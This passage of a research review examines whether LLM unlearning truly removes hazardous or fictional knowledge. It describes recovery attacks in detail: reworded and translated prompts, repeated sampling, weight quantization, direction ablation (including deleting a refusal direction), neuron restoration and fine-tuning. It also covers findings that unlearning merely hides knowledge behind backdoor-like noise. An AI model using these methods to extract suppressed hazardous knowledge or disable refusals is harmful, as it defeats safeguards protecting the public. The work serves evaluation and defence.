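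They recommend that testers report how much information a test could inject, and limit attackers to a fixed budget. Testing on held-out facts comes close to a budget of zero, provided that those facts are independent of the ones used for retraining. Deeb and Roger checked that Random Birthdays meets this condition, but their Years and WMDP-Deduped results rely on the judgement that learning one fact doesn't help with another. Checking that judgement would take a model that never saw the facts. For knowledge from the original training, that means a model whose developers filtered the material out beforehand.

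## Can the knowledge be found without retraining the model?

Testing a model without retraining it avoids the question of what retraining taught. It also removes the need to build a comparison model that was never trained on the knowledge, which takes a lot of compute. A tester can reword the question, round off the weights, or read and edit the model's activations while it runs. If a lost ability returns under one of these treatments, the model cannot have learned it from retraining.

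This doesn't rule out every other explanation. Feng and colleagues' calculation about the 100-token string applies to any optimised prompt or edit, and a model can also guess correctly.

### Asking the question differently

Rewording the prompt needs no access to the weights, so it also works on a model that a company keeps on its own servers. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used it to check whether good benchmark scores are reliable. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU's invented authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Four of them change the weights: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The other two don't change the weights. SPUL learns a few extra input vectors that steer the model away from the forgotten material, and ICUL adds worked examples to the prompt, including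 a wrong answer to the question.

Gupta and colleagues then attacked the four methods that change the weights, using the 40 questions about two authors the models were meant to forget. A separate model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role-play, hypothetical framing and text to complete, and rewrote the ones that failed. A judge model compared each reply with the reference answer and gave it a leakage score between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues count any score above 0.2 as a leak.

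| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Replies that leaked, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not attacked |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not attacked |

Gupta and colleagues' "unprotected base model" leaked in 87.5% of replies. By this measure, unlearning achieved very little, although all four methods comfortably passed TOFU's test.

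The leakage rates are hard to interpret without a rate for a model that never saw the two authors. Gupta and colleagues had such a model, since forget quality requires one as a reference, but they give no leakage rate for it. If it leaked in 20% of replies, NPO closed 14.7 of the 67.5 points between the original model and the never-trained one, or 22%. If it leaked in 70%, NPO closed 84% of the gap. It is also unclear which model the 87.5% refers to, though presumably it is the one fine-tuned on all the authors, before unlearning. If it were Llama before that fine-tuning, a model with no knowledge of the authors would leak more than any of the unlearned ones, and the measure would be useless.

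A high rate for a never-trained model is plausible because some answers are easy to guess. The paper's main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose surname means "the Kuwaiti". The judge is also lenient. It gave a score of 0.739 to a reply that said his parents were an architect and a journalist, when in TOFU they are a florist and a game developer. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found that the judge had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak.

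Other replies can't be guesses. An NPO model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about how the professions of Nikolai Abilov's parents shaped his writing. Leakage scores for the same question and prompt style were also only weakly correlated between methods (from −0.02 to 0.29). If most leaks were lucky guesses, the same easy questions should have produced leaks in every model, though an unreliable judge would also weaken the correlations. So some of the knowledge clearly survived, but the true share could be well below three quarters.

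Clever prompting seems to have contributed little to the leaks. The most direct style, which more or less just asks the question, produced leaks in 77.5% to 82.5% of replies, at least as many as the average style. So TOFU's forget quality and the leakage rate give conflicting results even when the model gets a nearly plain question. One reason may be that forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test, which can easily miss a real difference with only 40 questions.

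Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages, and only about 3% of the replies leaked. Here they measured leakage by how much the wording of the reply overlapped with the reference answer. Unless they also translated the reference answers, a correct reply in Arabic would have had almost no overlap. That could explain why the leak rate was zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese but 10% for German.

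### How often does the model answer at all?

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that translating questions could make a large difference. They made Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn biology and cybersecurity, using RMU and LLMU, a version of gradient ascent that also keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original's. They then tried simple changes to the prompt, such as putting five answered questions from an unrelated subject before the real one, replacing technical terms with common words, or translating the question.

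They also recorded accuracy in two ways. The first counts any reply that isn't one of the four options as wrong, and the second includes only the questions for which the model chose an option. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of questions the model answered. The table shows some of their WMDP results, in percent.

| Model and prompt | Right, out of all questions | Right, when it chose an option | Questions answered |
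|---|---|---|---|
| Llama LLMU, biology, plain question | 3.0 | 59.4 | 5 |
| Llama LLMU, biology, in Hindi | 37.4 | 48.6 | 77 |
| Llama LLMU, cyber, plain question | 1.0 | 51.4 | 2 |
| Llama LLMU, cyber, in Farsi | 17.8 | 46.8 | 38 |
| Zephyr RMU, biology, plain question | 14.6 | 39.1 | 37 |
| Zephyr RMU, biology, after five law questions | 27.4 | 35.0 | 78 |

Doshi and Stickland report the gains as percentages. The largest, 1,750%, is for the cybersecurity questions in Farsi, where the model's score rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the 25% that guessing would give. Translation made the model answer about twenty times as many questions, and when it answered, it was right about as often as the original Llama, which scored 46.6%. LLMU had mostly stopped the model from choosing an option. Some of the accuracy on answered questions could come from selection, if the model tends to answer the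 ones it is surest of, but this is less of a worry when it answers hundreds of them.

The RMU models, by contrast, were right only 30% to 40% of the time when they answered plain WMDP questions, and the prompts made them answer more often but not more accurately. This is consistent with RMU scrambling the model's computation, which would make its answers bad even when a prompt gets it to answer.

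None of the tested prompts recovered anything useful from the Llama RMU model on WMDP. But after Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the same model on general web text, it scored 72.0% on the biology questions, slightly above the original model's 71.0%. So a model can still hold nearly all of the knowledge even when no prompt in a test recovers it.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, compared eight unlearning methods on three model families. They also found RMU robust to prompting, along with TAR, a method designed to survive later fine-tuning. Another method, ELM, was not; putting unrelated Hindi filler text before the question brought its accuracy back to 57.3%. Prompting tests therefore seem better at telling apart ways of suppressing knowledge than at telling suppression from removal.

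### Indirect questions and repeated sampling

A reworded question usually still asks for the same part of a fact. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses direct, reverse and indirect questions. For the fact that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, a direct question names the shuttle and asks for the time. A reverse question gives the time and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question asks how long into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened, without naming the shuttle, so the model must first work out which disaster that was. The paper trains models to forget using direct and reverse questions, keeps the indirect ones for testing, and counts a fact as forgotten only if none of the questions about it gets the model to reveal it.

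This is a sensible standard, since an attacker needs only one question that works. Indirect questions seem to get more out of unlearned models. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested five methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, and for most of the models, recovery rates were higher on multi-step questions than on direct ones. The paper concludes that unlearning blocks the direct route to a fact but leaves the relations between facts largely intact. That may be right, but multi-step questions also contain more clues. A model that has lost a fact might still work it out from those clues and its other knowledge, so the comparison should include a model never trained on the fact, too.

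A tester can also simply ask many times. Many benchmarks look at one reply per question, usually the most probable one, but a chatbot normally picks its words at random in proportion to their probabilities. *Leak@k*, a paper at ICML 2026, measures how likely forgotten knowledge is to reappear somewhere in $k$ replies, and finds that it keeps leaking across methods on TOFU, WMDP and a benchmark called MUSE. If each reply is correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent replies is correct is

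$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

An answer that appears in a single reply with probability $p = 0.02$ has about an 87% chance of appearing at least once in $k = 100$ independent replies.

The same formula applies to guessing, though. A model that has never heard of Carmen Montenegro but guesses historical fiction for one invented author in fifty would have an 87% chance of naming her genre at least once in a hundred replies. Repeated sampling is good evidence of knowledge when the answer is practically impossible to guess, such as a phone number or a long passage of a novel, and weak evidence when there are few possible answers. It is also a poor measure of what an attacker gains, because someone who gets a hundred different answers must still find out which is right.

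### Rounding off the weights

Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower precision so that it takes less memory. People do this routinely to run open models on ordinary computers. Each weight $w$ becomes the nearest multiple of a step size $s$:

$$w' = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s).$$

A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. With a step of 0.05, for example, these could run from −0.40 to 0.35.

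Rounding can accidentally undo unlearning. Suppose a weight is 0.112 in the original model and 0.108 after unlearning. Both round to 0.10 at 4 bits, so the 4-bit versions of the two models have the same weight. With 8 bits, the steps are sixteen times finer, and the two weights round to different values. If unlearning moves a weight by $\delta$, which is smaller than the step size $s$, and the weight is equally likely to be anywhere between two steps, the chance that it rounds to a different value is $\delta/s$. If a typical change is 5% of a step, about 95% of the weights will round to the same value in both models. Retain losses and low learning rates keep changes small so that the rest of the model still works, but this also makes the changes vulnerable to rounding.

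Recovery through rounding would be unusually clean evidence. The procedure uses no text, no questions and no access to the original model, only the unlearned weights. In terms of Deeb and Roger's definition, with $Q$ for rounding,

$$I(Q(U(\theta)); Y) \le I(U(\theta); Y),$$

because no calculation on the unlearned weights can add information about the answer $Y$ that the weights don't already contain. If the rounded model answers held-out questions well above the level of a never-trained model, the answers were in the unlearned weights.

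A comparison with a model never trained on the forgotten data is still necessary. For this reason, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, which sets out to test this weakness, uses TOFU. Some of the texts in the MUSE benchmark may have been in the models' original training data, so a good score after compression wouldn't necessarily mean that unlearning had failed. TOFU's questions are about invented authors, so a model trained only on the retained authors can serve as the control.

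A failure to recover knowledge by rounding a model's weights is much weaker evidence than a success. Xu and colleagues recovered nothing by storing their heavily unlearned models at lower precision, but retraining restored the same models completely. Rounding undoes only changes that are small compared with the rounding step, so a method can pass this test just by moving the weights a bit further.

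### Deleting one direction

Someone who has the weights can also change the model's activations while it runs. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai did this in their work on RMU, mentioned in the first section, to clear the junk out of the activations. RMU's forget loss pulls the activations for all hazardous text towards the same vector, $c\,\mathbf{u}$, so most of the damage should lie along one line in activation space, and it should be possible to subtract it.

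To find the line, the tester takes the difference between the two models' average activations on prompts about the forgotten subject, as Łucki and colleagues did, and scales it to length 1:

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \frac{\mu_{unlearned} - \mu_{original}}{\lVert \mu_{unlearned} - \mu_{original} \rVert}.$$

Direction ablation then removes from every activation $\mathbf{h}$ the part that points this way:

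$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

If an activation had only three numbers, $(10.2,\ 0.3,\ -0.5)$, and the direction were $(1, 0, 0)$, ablation would change the activation to $(0,\ 0.3,\ -0.5)$. It would remove the large number that swamped the others but would not change the small ones, which may differ from question to question.

If RMU had minimised its forget loss completely, every token of hazardous text would have the same activation, $c\,\mathbf{u}$, and deleting that direction would leave nothing. Arditi and Chughtai recovered much of Zephyr-7B's hazardous knowledge by deleting it, which means that RMU had added a large junk component to activations that still carried the information the later layers needed. Łucki and colleagues' ablation results on the same kind of model, which slightly exceeded the original score, are consistent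 with this.

The deleted direction is very unlikely to have carried the answers into the model. It has thousands of entries, so in principle it could hold them, but it is an average over many prompts, and nobody adjusted it to improve the score. The edit is also the same for every question, so it would be very strange for it to supply B as the answer to one question and D as the answer to the next. A more realistic objection is that the tester needs the original model to find the direction, and an outsider may not have that model.

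### Six unlearned models and three probes

A participant in a 2026 course project repeated the ablation test on a different model and with more methods. The project used six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, published by other groups, that had unlearned WMDP's biology material. The methods were RMU, NPO, gradient difference, IDK-AP (which trains the model to reply that it doesn't know), and variants of RMU and NPO with an extra term, ILU, meant to help the unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions.

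The first probe tested whether unlearning had only taught the models to refuse. Arditi et al. had found that refusal in chat models depends mostly on a single direction in the activations. If an unlearned model refuses biology questions the same way it refuses harmful requests, deleting its refusal direction should make it answer them again.

Only the ILU version of RMU had a clean refusal direction. Deleting it cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but didn't improve its biology score, and the statistical margin ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. RMU's effect in that model therefore isn't ordinary refusal. The probe was inconclusive for the other five models. For example, the IDK-AP model had stopped refusing harmful requests altogether, and both NPO models and the gradient-difference model produced text too broken to judge. Unlearning had therefore damaged the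 safety training of some of these models, which neither WMDP nor MMLU measures.

The second probe was direction ablation, following Arditi and Chughtai. The third was fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This does retrain the model, but on text with no biology, so it avoids the objection that Łucki and colleagues' retain set consisted of general biology. The table gives the recovered share for both probes and the change in MMLU accuracy after the maths training.

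| Model | WMDP biology after unlearning | Recovered share, direction ablation | Recovered share, maths training | MMLU change, maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 0.57 | 0.92 | −3.3 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.3% | 0.61 | 0.61 | −5.9 |
| NPO | 26.6% | 0.64 | 0.48 | −1.8 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 0.19 | 0.14 | −6.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | none confirmed | 0.59 | +29.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | none confirmed | 0.37 | +2.4 |

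The ablation figures are the best of several settings (16 for each method not based on RMU), so they slightly favour recovery. But in the project's controls, deleting random directions, or a matched direction built in the same way, had no significant effect, and MMLU scores stayed flat. This indicates that the gain was specific to the direction that unlearning had added.

The gradient-difference row shows why a recovery test needs a general test alongside it. After maths training, the model's WMDP score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had reduced the model to guessing on both tests, and maths training helped it recover across subjects. Without the MMLU scores, this would look like a strong recovery of biology in particular.

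For questions whose answer had changed after the intervention, the project then checked whether the model's written explanation supported the correct option. It did for only 40% of the RMU model's changed answers and 47% of the ILU version's. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the chosen option or was incoherent, or the model picked the right letter but wrote nothing that supported it.

The 40% rate of sound explanations for recovered answers does not show that more than half of the recovery is false. Even on questions that the RMU model got right both before and after the intervention, only 63% of the explanations were sound, so much of the incoherence comes from the unlearned model itself. Lucky guesses account for another part. If a model scores 53.9% by knowing some answers and guessing the others, it knows about 39% of them, and roughly 29% of its correct answers are luck. The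 percentages are also consistent with samples of about 30 answers, which would put a margin of some 18 points either way on the 40%. Still, the gap between 40% and 63% suggests that recovered answers are weaker evidence of knowledge than answers the model never lost.

### Letters or answers

Almost all the scores so far depend on how the tester gets the answer from the model, and changing that can be enough to find the knowledge. The clearest demonstration is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, one of them on its fellowship programme. They examined public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

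The usual WMDP score is based on which option letter the model finds most probable. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities the model gives to the text of each possible answer. They applied both measures to 23 unlearned models, using all 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Accuracy by letter had fallen towards the 25% expected from guessing, but when scored on answer text, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions that the original model had got right.

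Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, with the options Sydney, Canberra, Perth and Melbourne. To give the right letter, it has to read the list, recognise the right city, and connect that city with the letter B. To rank the answers by probability, it only has to assign "Canberra" a higher probability than "Perth" as a continuation of the question. Noise that disrupts any of the steps needed to give the letter will ruin the letter score but may leave the ranking intact.

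The figure of 14 needs some care because "most" means only more than half. A model trained without any cybersecurity text would also rank some correct answers first, because it would have general knowledge of computing and because wrong options are sometimes less natural phrases. Restricting the test to questions that the original model got right makes such correct answers more likely, since those questions will tend to be easier. A model that barely passes half could therefore have lost a good deal of its cybersecurity knowledge.

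But there is also evidence that 14 is too low. The most detailed press account, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that models unlearned with K-FADE and with CUT (RMU's former name) ranked the correct answer first for only 32% to 47% of questions, so they would presumably fall outside the 14. When Shone and Dunlap removed the single direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions, the figure rose to between 72% and 84%. Those models therefore still had the knowledge, even though ranking the answers hadn't revealed it.

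The result seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, who found that a restored RMU model looked more knowledgeable when scored on answer letters than when it had to write the answer. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, found that multiple-choice prompts drew the fewest leaks from every unlearning method. Probably no format always reveals the most. Each method disturbs some routes from the question to the answer more than others, and training or prompting in one format restores answers in that format first. To judge removal, the relevant score is the best one across all formats, provided that a never-trained model is also judged by its best score across the same formats.

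### Noise, and suppression near the output

Shone and Dunlap then looked for the neurons responsible. A neuron in a feed-forward block adds one fixed vector to the model's running list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's activation. If unlearning makes the activation fifty times larger, the neuron's contribution becomes fifty times larger but keeps the same direction. By comparing each neuron before and after unlearning, they could see which ones behaved differently and on what kind of text.

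They found two mechanisms. In the methods that do best on the standard test, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before, according to Infobae, but stay weak on other text. The extra activation is noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, which here is any text about cybersecurity. This explains why direction ablation works on RMU, because a few neurons that add the same vectors to every cybersecurity text will shift all the activations the same way.

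With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model instead seems to calculate the right answer in its middle layers and then suppress it in the last ones. 凤凰网 reports that unlearning made neurons that were already active on all kinds of text 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times stronger with TAR. Because these neurons aren't specific to the unlearned topic, the damage extends to ordinary text. This would explain the gibberish and lower MMLU scores in many gradient ascent experiments.

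The late suppression resembles the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in small models, a thin layer of new behaviour over an ability that still works. The two mechanisms also call for different probes, because reading answers from the middle layers should succeed if the suppression happens near the output but fail if noise disrupts the calculation before there is an answer to read. Łucki and colleagues recovered almost nothing when they read the middle layers of an RMU model. This is at most weak evidence for removal, since triggered noise would give the same result.

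In several of the models, Shone and Dunlap returned only a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning. Some of the suppressed answers then ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

This is strong evidence that a small part of the network was hiding the knowledge. It is slightly weaker evidence that the knowledge was still in the rest of the network, because the restored neurons come from the original model and could in theory bring knowledge back with them. That would be a serious objection if a tenth of the network had been restored, but a few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold the answers to many unrelated questions, particularly since Shone and Dunlap's companion article concludes that models spread facts over many neurons. The random control is less reassuring than it sounds, because if unlearning changed most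 neurons very little, restoring a random few dozen would do almost nothing whether or not the chosen ones carried knowledge. A better control would restore neurons that had changed just as much but were not identified as noisy.

Shone and Dunlap suggest why methods that hide knowledge look best. Developers judge an unlearning method by a low WMDP score and an undamaged MMLU score. Cybersecurity knowledge is tied to general computing knowledge, so a method that really removed it would probably lose points on MMLU, while noise that appears only on cybersecurity text lowers the WMDP score and leaves MMLU undamaged. According to Infobae, they also doubt whether a trained model can fully forget cybersecurity knowledge that wasn't in the forget set. Their explanation is plausible and fits Xu and colleagues' difficulty in finding forgetting that is irreversible and leaves the rest of the model intact.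 But it concerns the incentives that benchmarks create, and Inc. Russia, a business magazine, rightly notes that results from particular models and methods don't show that removal is impossible.

The study also doesn't measure what anyone could do with the hidden knowledge. A model that gives the correct option a higher probability than three wrong ones isn't necessarily able to explain it, let alone help with an attack. Restoring neurons, like most tests that look inside the model, also requires the original weights. A developer always has those, so such tests are practical for checking a model before release. Someone with only the unlearned model would have to find the noisy neurons from their behaviour, perhaps by looking for ones that activate unusually strongly on a single subject, or retrain the model.

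## Can unlearning after training be made to withstand retraining?

Retraining has undone nearly every unlearning method so far. Since 2024, several groups have tried to design unlearning methods with greater tamper resistance, which is the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore an ability that a developer has removed or withheld.

High tamper resistance doesn't always mean the capability was removed. A model could keep everything it knew and still be slow to retrain if unlearning left its weights where fine-tuning makes little progress. Ruling this out requires comparing the model with one never trained on the data it was meant to unlearn, which few studies do.

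### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, has the developer play the attacker during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning, and then repeat four steps:

1. Copy the model several times and fine-tune each copy on the forbidden subject, with different settings.
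2. For each copy, compute the small change in weights that would make it worse at that subject, and average these changes.
3. Apply the average to the original model, along with a change that protects its performance on the retain set.
4. Discard the copies and start again.

In symbols, TAR minimises

$$\lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{attack}\left[L_{TR}(attack(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{retain}\,L_{retain}(\theta),$$

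where $L_{TR}$ is low if the attacked copy does badly at the forbidden subject, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. Tracing the gradient back through every step of a simulated attack may not be feasible, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift of the weights. Whatever change would hurt the copy then also serves as the change for the original.

The results depended heavily on the choice of $L_{TR}$. When it was the attacker's own prediction loss with the sign reversed, the model learned to make that loss explode during the attacker's first few steps, but the loss stayed low at later steps, so an attacker only had to keep training. Tamirisa and colleagues did much better by maximising the copy's uncertainty about the next token. Over 750 steps of TAR, this eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout its training.

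TAR is designed to withstand an attacker who fine-tunes for about 500 steps and has far less compute than it takes to train a model from scratch. It is not designed to stop prompt attacks. The tests covered all three WMDP subjects and used up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which varied the learning rate, optimiser, batch size and data. Some of these attacks were added after they broke earlier versions of the method. On average over the attacks, TAR kept WMDP accuracy much lower than 12 other safeguards did, at similar MMLU scores.

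Averaging over attacks can overstate a model's protection, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. If 25 attacks left a model at 25% and a 26th restored it to 65%, the average would be 26.5%, which would look like almost perfect protection.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined safeguards of this kind in several case studies and found that TAR's durability depended on the details of the test. They warn against relying heavily on such methods in their current state, and recommend that researchers limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threats that they have tested rigorously. By that standard, it may be fair to claim that TAR resists 500 steps of these 26 attacks, but not that it resists fine-tuning in general.

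Even if TAR resisted every attack, that would be weak evidence that it removes capabilities. TAR trains a model so that attacked copies of it perform badly, and a model can meet that objective without losing any information. Shone and Dunlap found evidence of suppression near the output of TAR models, which suggests that this is roughly what happens. TAR is better understood as suppression that also makes retraining harder.

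### Flattening the loss

Sharpness-aware unlearning, which Fan and colleagues proposed in 2025, also prepares for an attack, but for a much simpler one. It asks the forget loss to stay low at the current weights and also at every point within a small distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L_{forget}(\theta+\epsilon) + \alpha L_{retain}(\theta).$$

Finding the worst $\epsilon$ exactly is too hard, so the usual approximation is to take one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest and compute the update there. If training succeeds, the forget loss is flat around the model's weights, so small changes to them have little effect on what the model has forgotten.

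Hundreds of retraining steps can carry the weights well beyond $\rho$, where the method offers no guarantee, and outside tests have been discouraging. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, retrained models on the forget set for 40 and for 500 steps, and sharpness-aware unlearning deteriorated significantly under the stronger attacks. So did RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's internal representations of the forget set. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that sharpness-aware training sometimes reduced recovery slightly, but it did so inconsistently and often reduced general ability.

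Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, saw no improvement from the technique. They point out that it is meant for methods that update every weight, so it may not have suited their setting. Still, three groups found little or no lasting benefit, which is a poor record for a method intended to resist retraining.

### Changing only what is specific to a fact

TAR and sharpness-aware unlearning both allow unlearning to do broad damage, and are designed to make that damage harder to repair. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, think the broad damage is what makes unlearning easy to reverse. If unlearning one fact about biology also breaks general biology concepts, an attacker who retrains the model on any biology text will repair those concepts, and the fact will come back with them.

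In one test, unlearning the harmless fact "The capital of France is Paris" in Llama-3.2-1B also acted against "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. Gradient descent uses every change that makes "Paris" less likely, including ones that damage the model's representation of the word "capital".

For a weight matrix with input activations $a$ and output gradients $g$, training changes the weights in proportion to $g a^\top$, so two facts with similar $a$ and $g$ get similar updates. Suppose the activations are $(10, 1, 0)$ for a sentence about Paris and $(10, 0, 1)$ for one about Madrid. Their cosine similarity is 0.99, almost all of it due to the large first number, which might represent something general, such as "a country's capital comes next". Without that number, the similarity is zero.

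CIR does this for real activations. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions that many texts share, and removes the average and the top components from both $a$ and $g$ before calculating the update. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components of the activations and 36 of the gradients. They also used a loss that lowers the overlap between a feed-forward block's current output and its original output on the forget set.

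Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B using Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts design. They unlearned all of the chosen WMDP facts, retrained the model on 80% of them for 100 epochs, and recorded the highest smoothed accuracy on the other 20%. They stopped unlearning as soon as the model's loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1%. Gradient difference and circuit breakers, the two methods they compared with CIR, had almost no effect under that limit, so they allowed those methods a 3% rise. They report that CIR still reduced post-retraining accuracy 80 times as much as the better of the two on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity.

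The factor of 80 is large mainly because the rival method barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy can fall by at most about 75 points before it reaches the level of guessing, so the rival must have lowered it by about one point at most. The test sets were also small, with about 22 held-out biology questions and 33 on cybersecurity, so one biology question changes accuracy by more than four points.

In 50 runs with variants of CIR on the cybersecurity facts, Sondej and Yang recorded the accuracy at the point where general damage began, when the loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%. They continued unlearning past that point and then retrained the model. Retraining recovered much of the accuracy lost after that point but none of the accuracy lost before it. They suggest that this explains Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates, since Deeb and Roger allowed a loss of up to 5% on retained material.

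### Why the dominant components come back

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from May 2026, measures the same effect directly. It splits Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set into principal components, a few of which account for most of the variation. Gradient ascent changed mainly these dominant components, and retraining reversed more than 90% of that change in many cases. The minor components changed much less, and retraining reversed less of the change.

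For a simplified, linear version of the model, the paper derives how much of the change along component $k$ retraining should undo:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}.$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If an attacker retrains until $cT = 3$, a component with variance 1 recovers by 95% and one with variance 0.01 by 3%. The attacker would need 100 times as many steps to recover the lower-variance component by 95%.

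This formula alone predicts only slower recovery, since every component eventually comes back. The paper also argues that minor components might never come back. Dominant components reflect what texts on a subject have in common, so updates from different retraining texts point the same way and add up, while updates to minor components, which reflect what is particular to each text, largely cancel out across related texts. An attacker who trains on other facts could then keep training indefinitely without restoring the forgotten one.

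Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) applies the idea to the loss, while CIR applies it to the update, so a developer can use both. MCU subtracts the average and the dominant components from the activations before computing an unlearning loss such as RMU's, so that unlearning acts mainly on the minor components. The MCU experiments also provide an independent test of CIR. The table shows accuracy on held-out facts after retraining on the other 80%. The recovered shares are calculated from the reported scores. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions, 64.0% on biology, 68.4% on the dates of historical events and 65.1% on MMLU.

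| Facts | Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Recovered share | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 0.90 | 52.8 |
| Cybersecurity | CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 0.45 | 65.0 |
| Cybersecurity | CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 0.18 | 64.7 |
| Biology | RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 0.62 | 45.5 |
| Biology | CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 0.18 | 64.8 |
| Biology | CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 0.09 | 64.5 |
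| Dates | RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 0.88 | 56.8 |
| Dates | CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 0.19 | 64.6 |
| Dates | CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 30.9 | 0.12 | 63.8 |

CIR also did well when other researchers tested it, and it barely lowered MMLU accuracy. Most of the improvement over RMU comes from CIR, because adding MCU alone to RMU lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. A control experiment does give some support to the idea behind MCU. Removing 32 dominant components left accuracy after retraining at 31.6%, compared with 36.9% for the same number of middling components and 37.6% for random directions. The paper reports similar gains from MCU on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, but no outside group seems to have tested it yet.

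These are the best results on recovery tests for any method that only fine-tunes the model, and scores of 26% to 32% after retraining are close to guessing. Some of the remaining recovery may be guesswork, such as picking the longest option. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which retraining had raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven.

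I think the test is weaker evidence about whether CIR and MCU remove the facts than about whether the older methods do.

Deeb and Roger's test depends on damage that the facts share, so it could miss a method that hides each fact separately. CIR and MCU come closer to this than any earlier method because they deliberately remove the shared part of the update. The test would give the same result whether they deleted each fact or only hid it behind its own small change.

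Unlearning may be able to remove a fact completely. If a layer stores a fact by raising the score for "Paris" by 3, and unlearning subtracts exactly 3, nothing is left to recover. But the loss doesn't ensure that unlearning stops there. If it subtracts 5, the remaining −2 still singles out "Paris", and someone could in principle recover the fact from it. The 20.2% score on the cybersecurity questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, could be a sign of this or could be chance. One test would be to retrain a CIR model and a model that never knew the forgotten facts on those facts themselves, and compare how quickly they learn. Neither paper's main experiments include that comparison.

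Unlearning in one language may also only partly carry over to others. In Sondej and Yang's example with an ordinary update, unlearning the Paris fact in English carried over to German at 54% strength, to Russian at 16% and to Portuguese at 4%. They conclude that developers would need to unlearn in other languages too. They also expect CIR to be less suited to removing tendencies, such as deceptiveness, because the representations behind a tendency may be common across ordinary text, and CIR assumes that common representations are irrelevant.

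### Editing concepts out of the weights

Another approach edits the weights that encode a concept, without fine-tuning. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, PISCES. Unlike pruning, PISCES removes only part of what a neuron contributes, which is useful because one neuron often serves several unrelated concepts.

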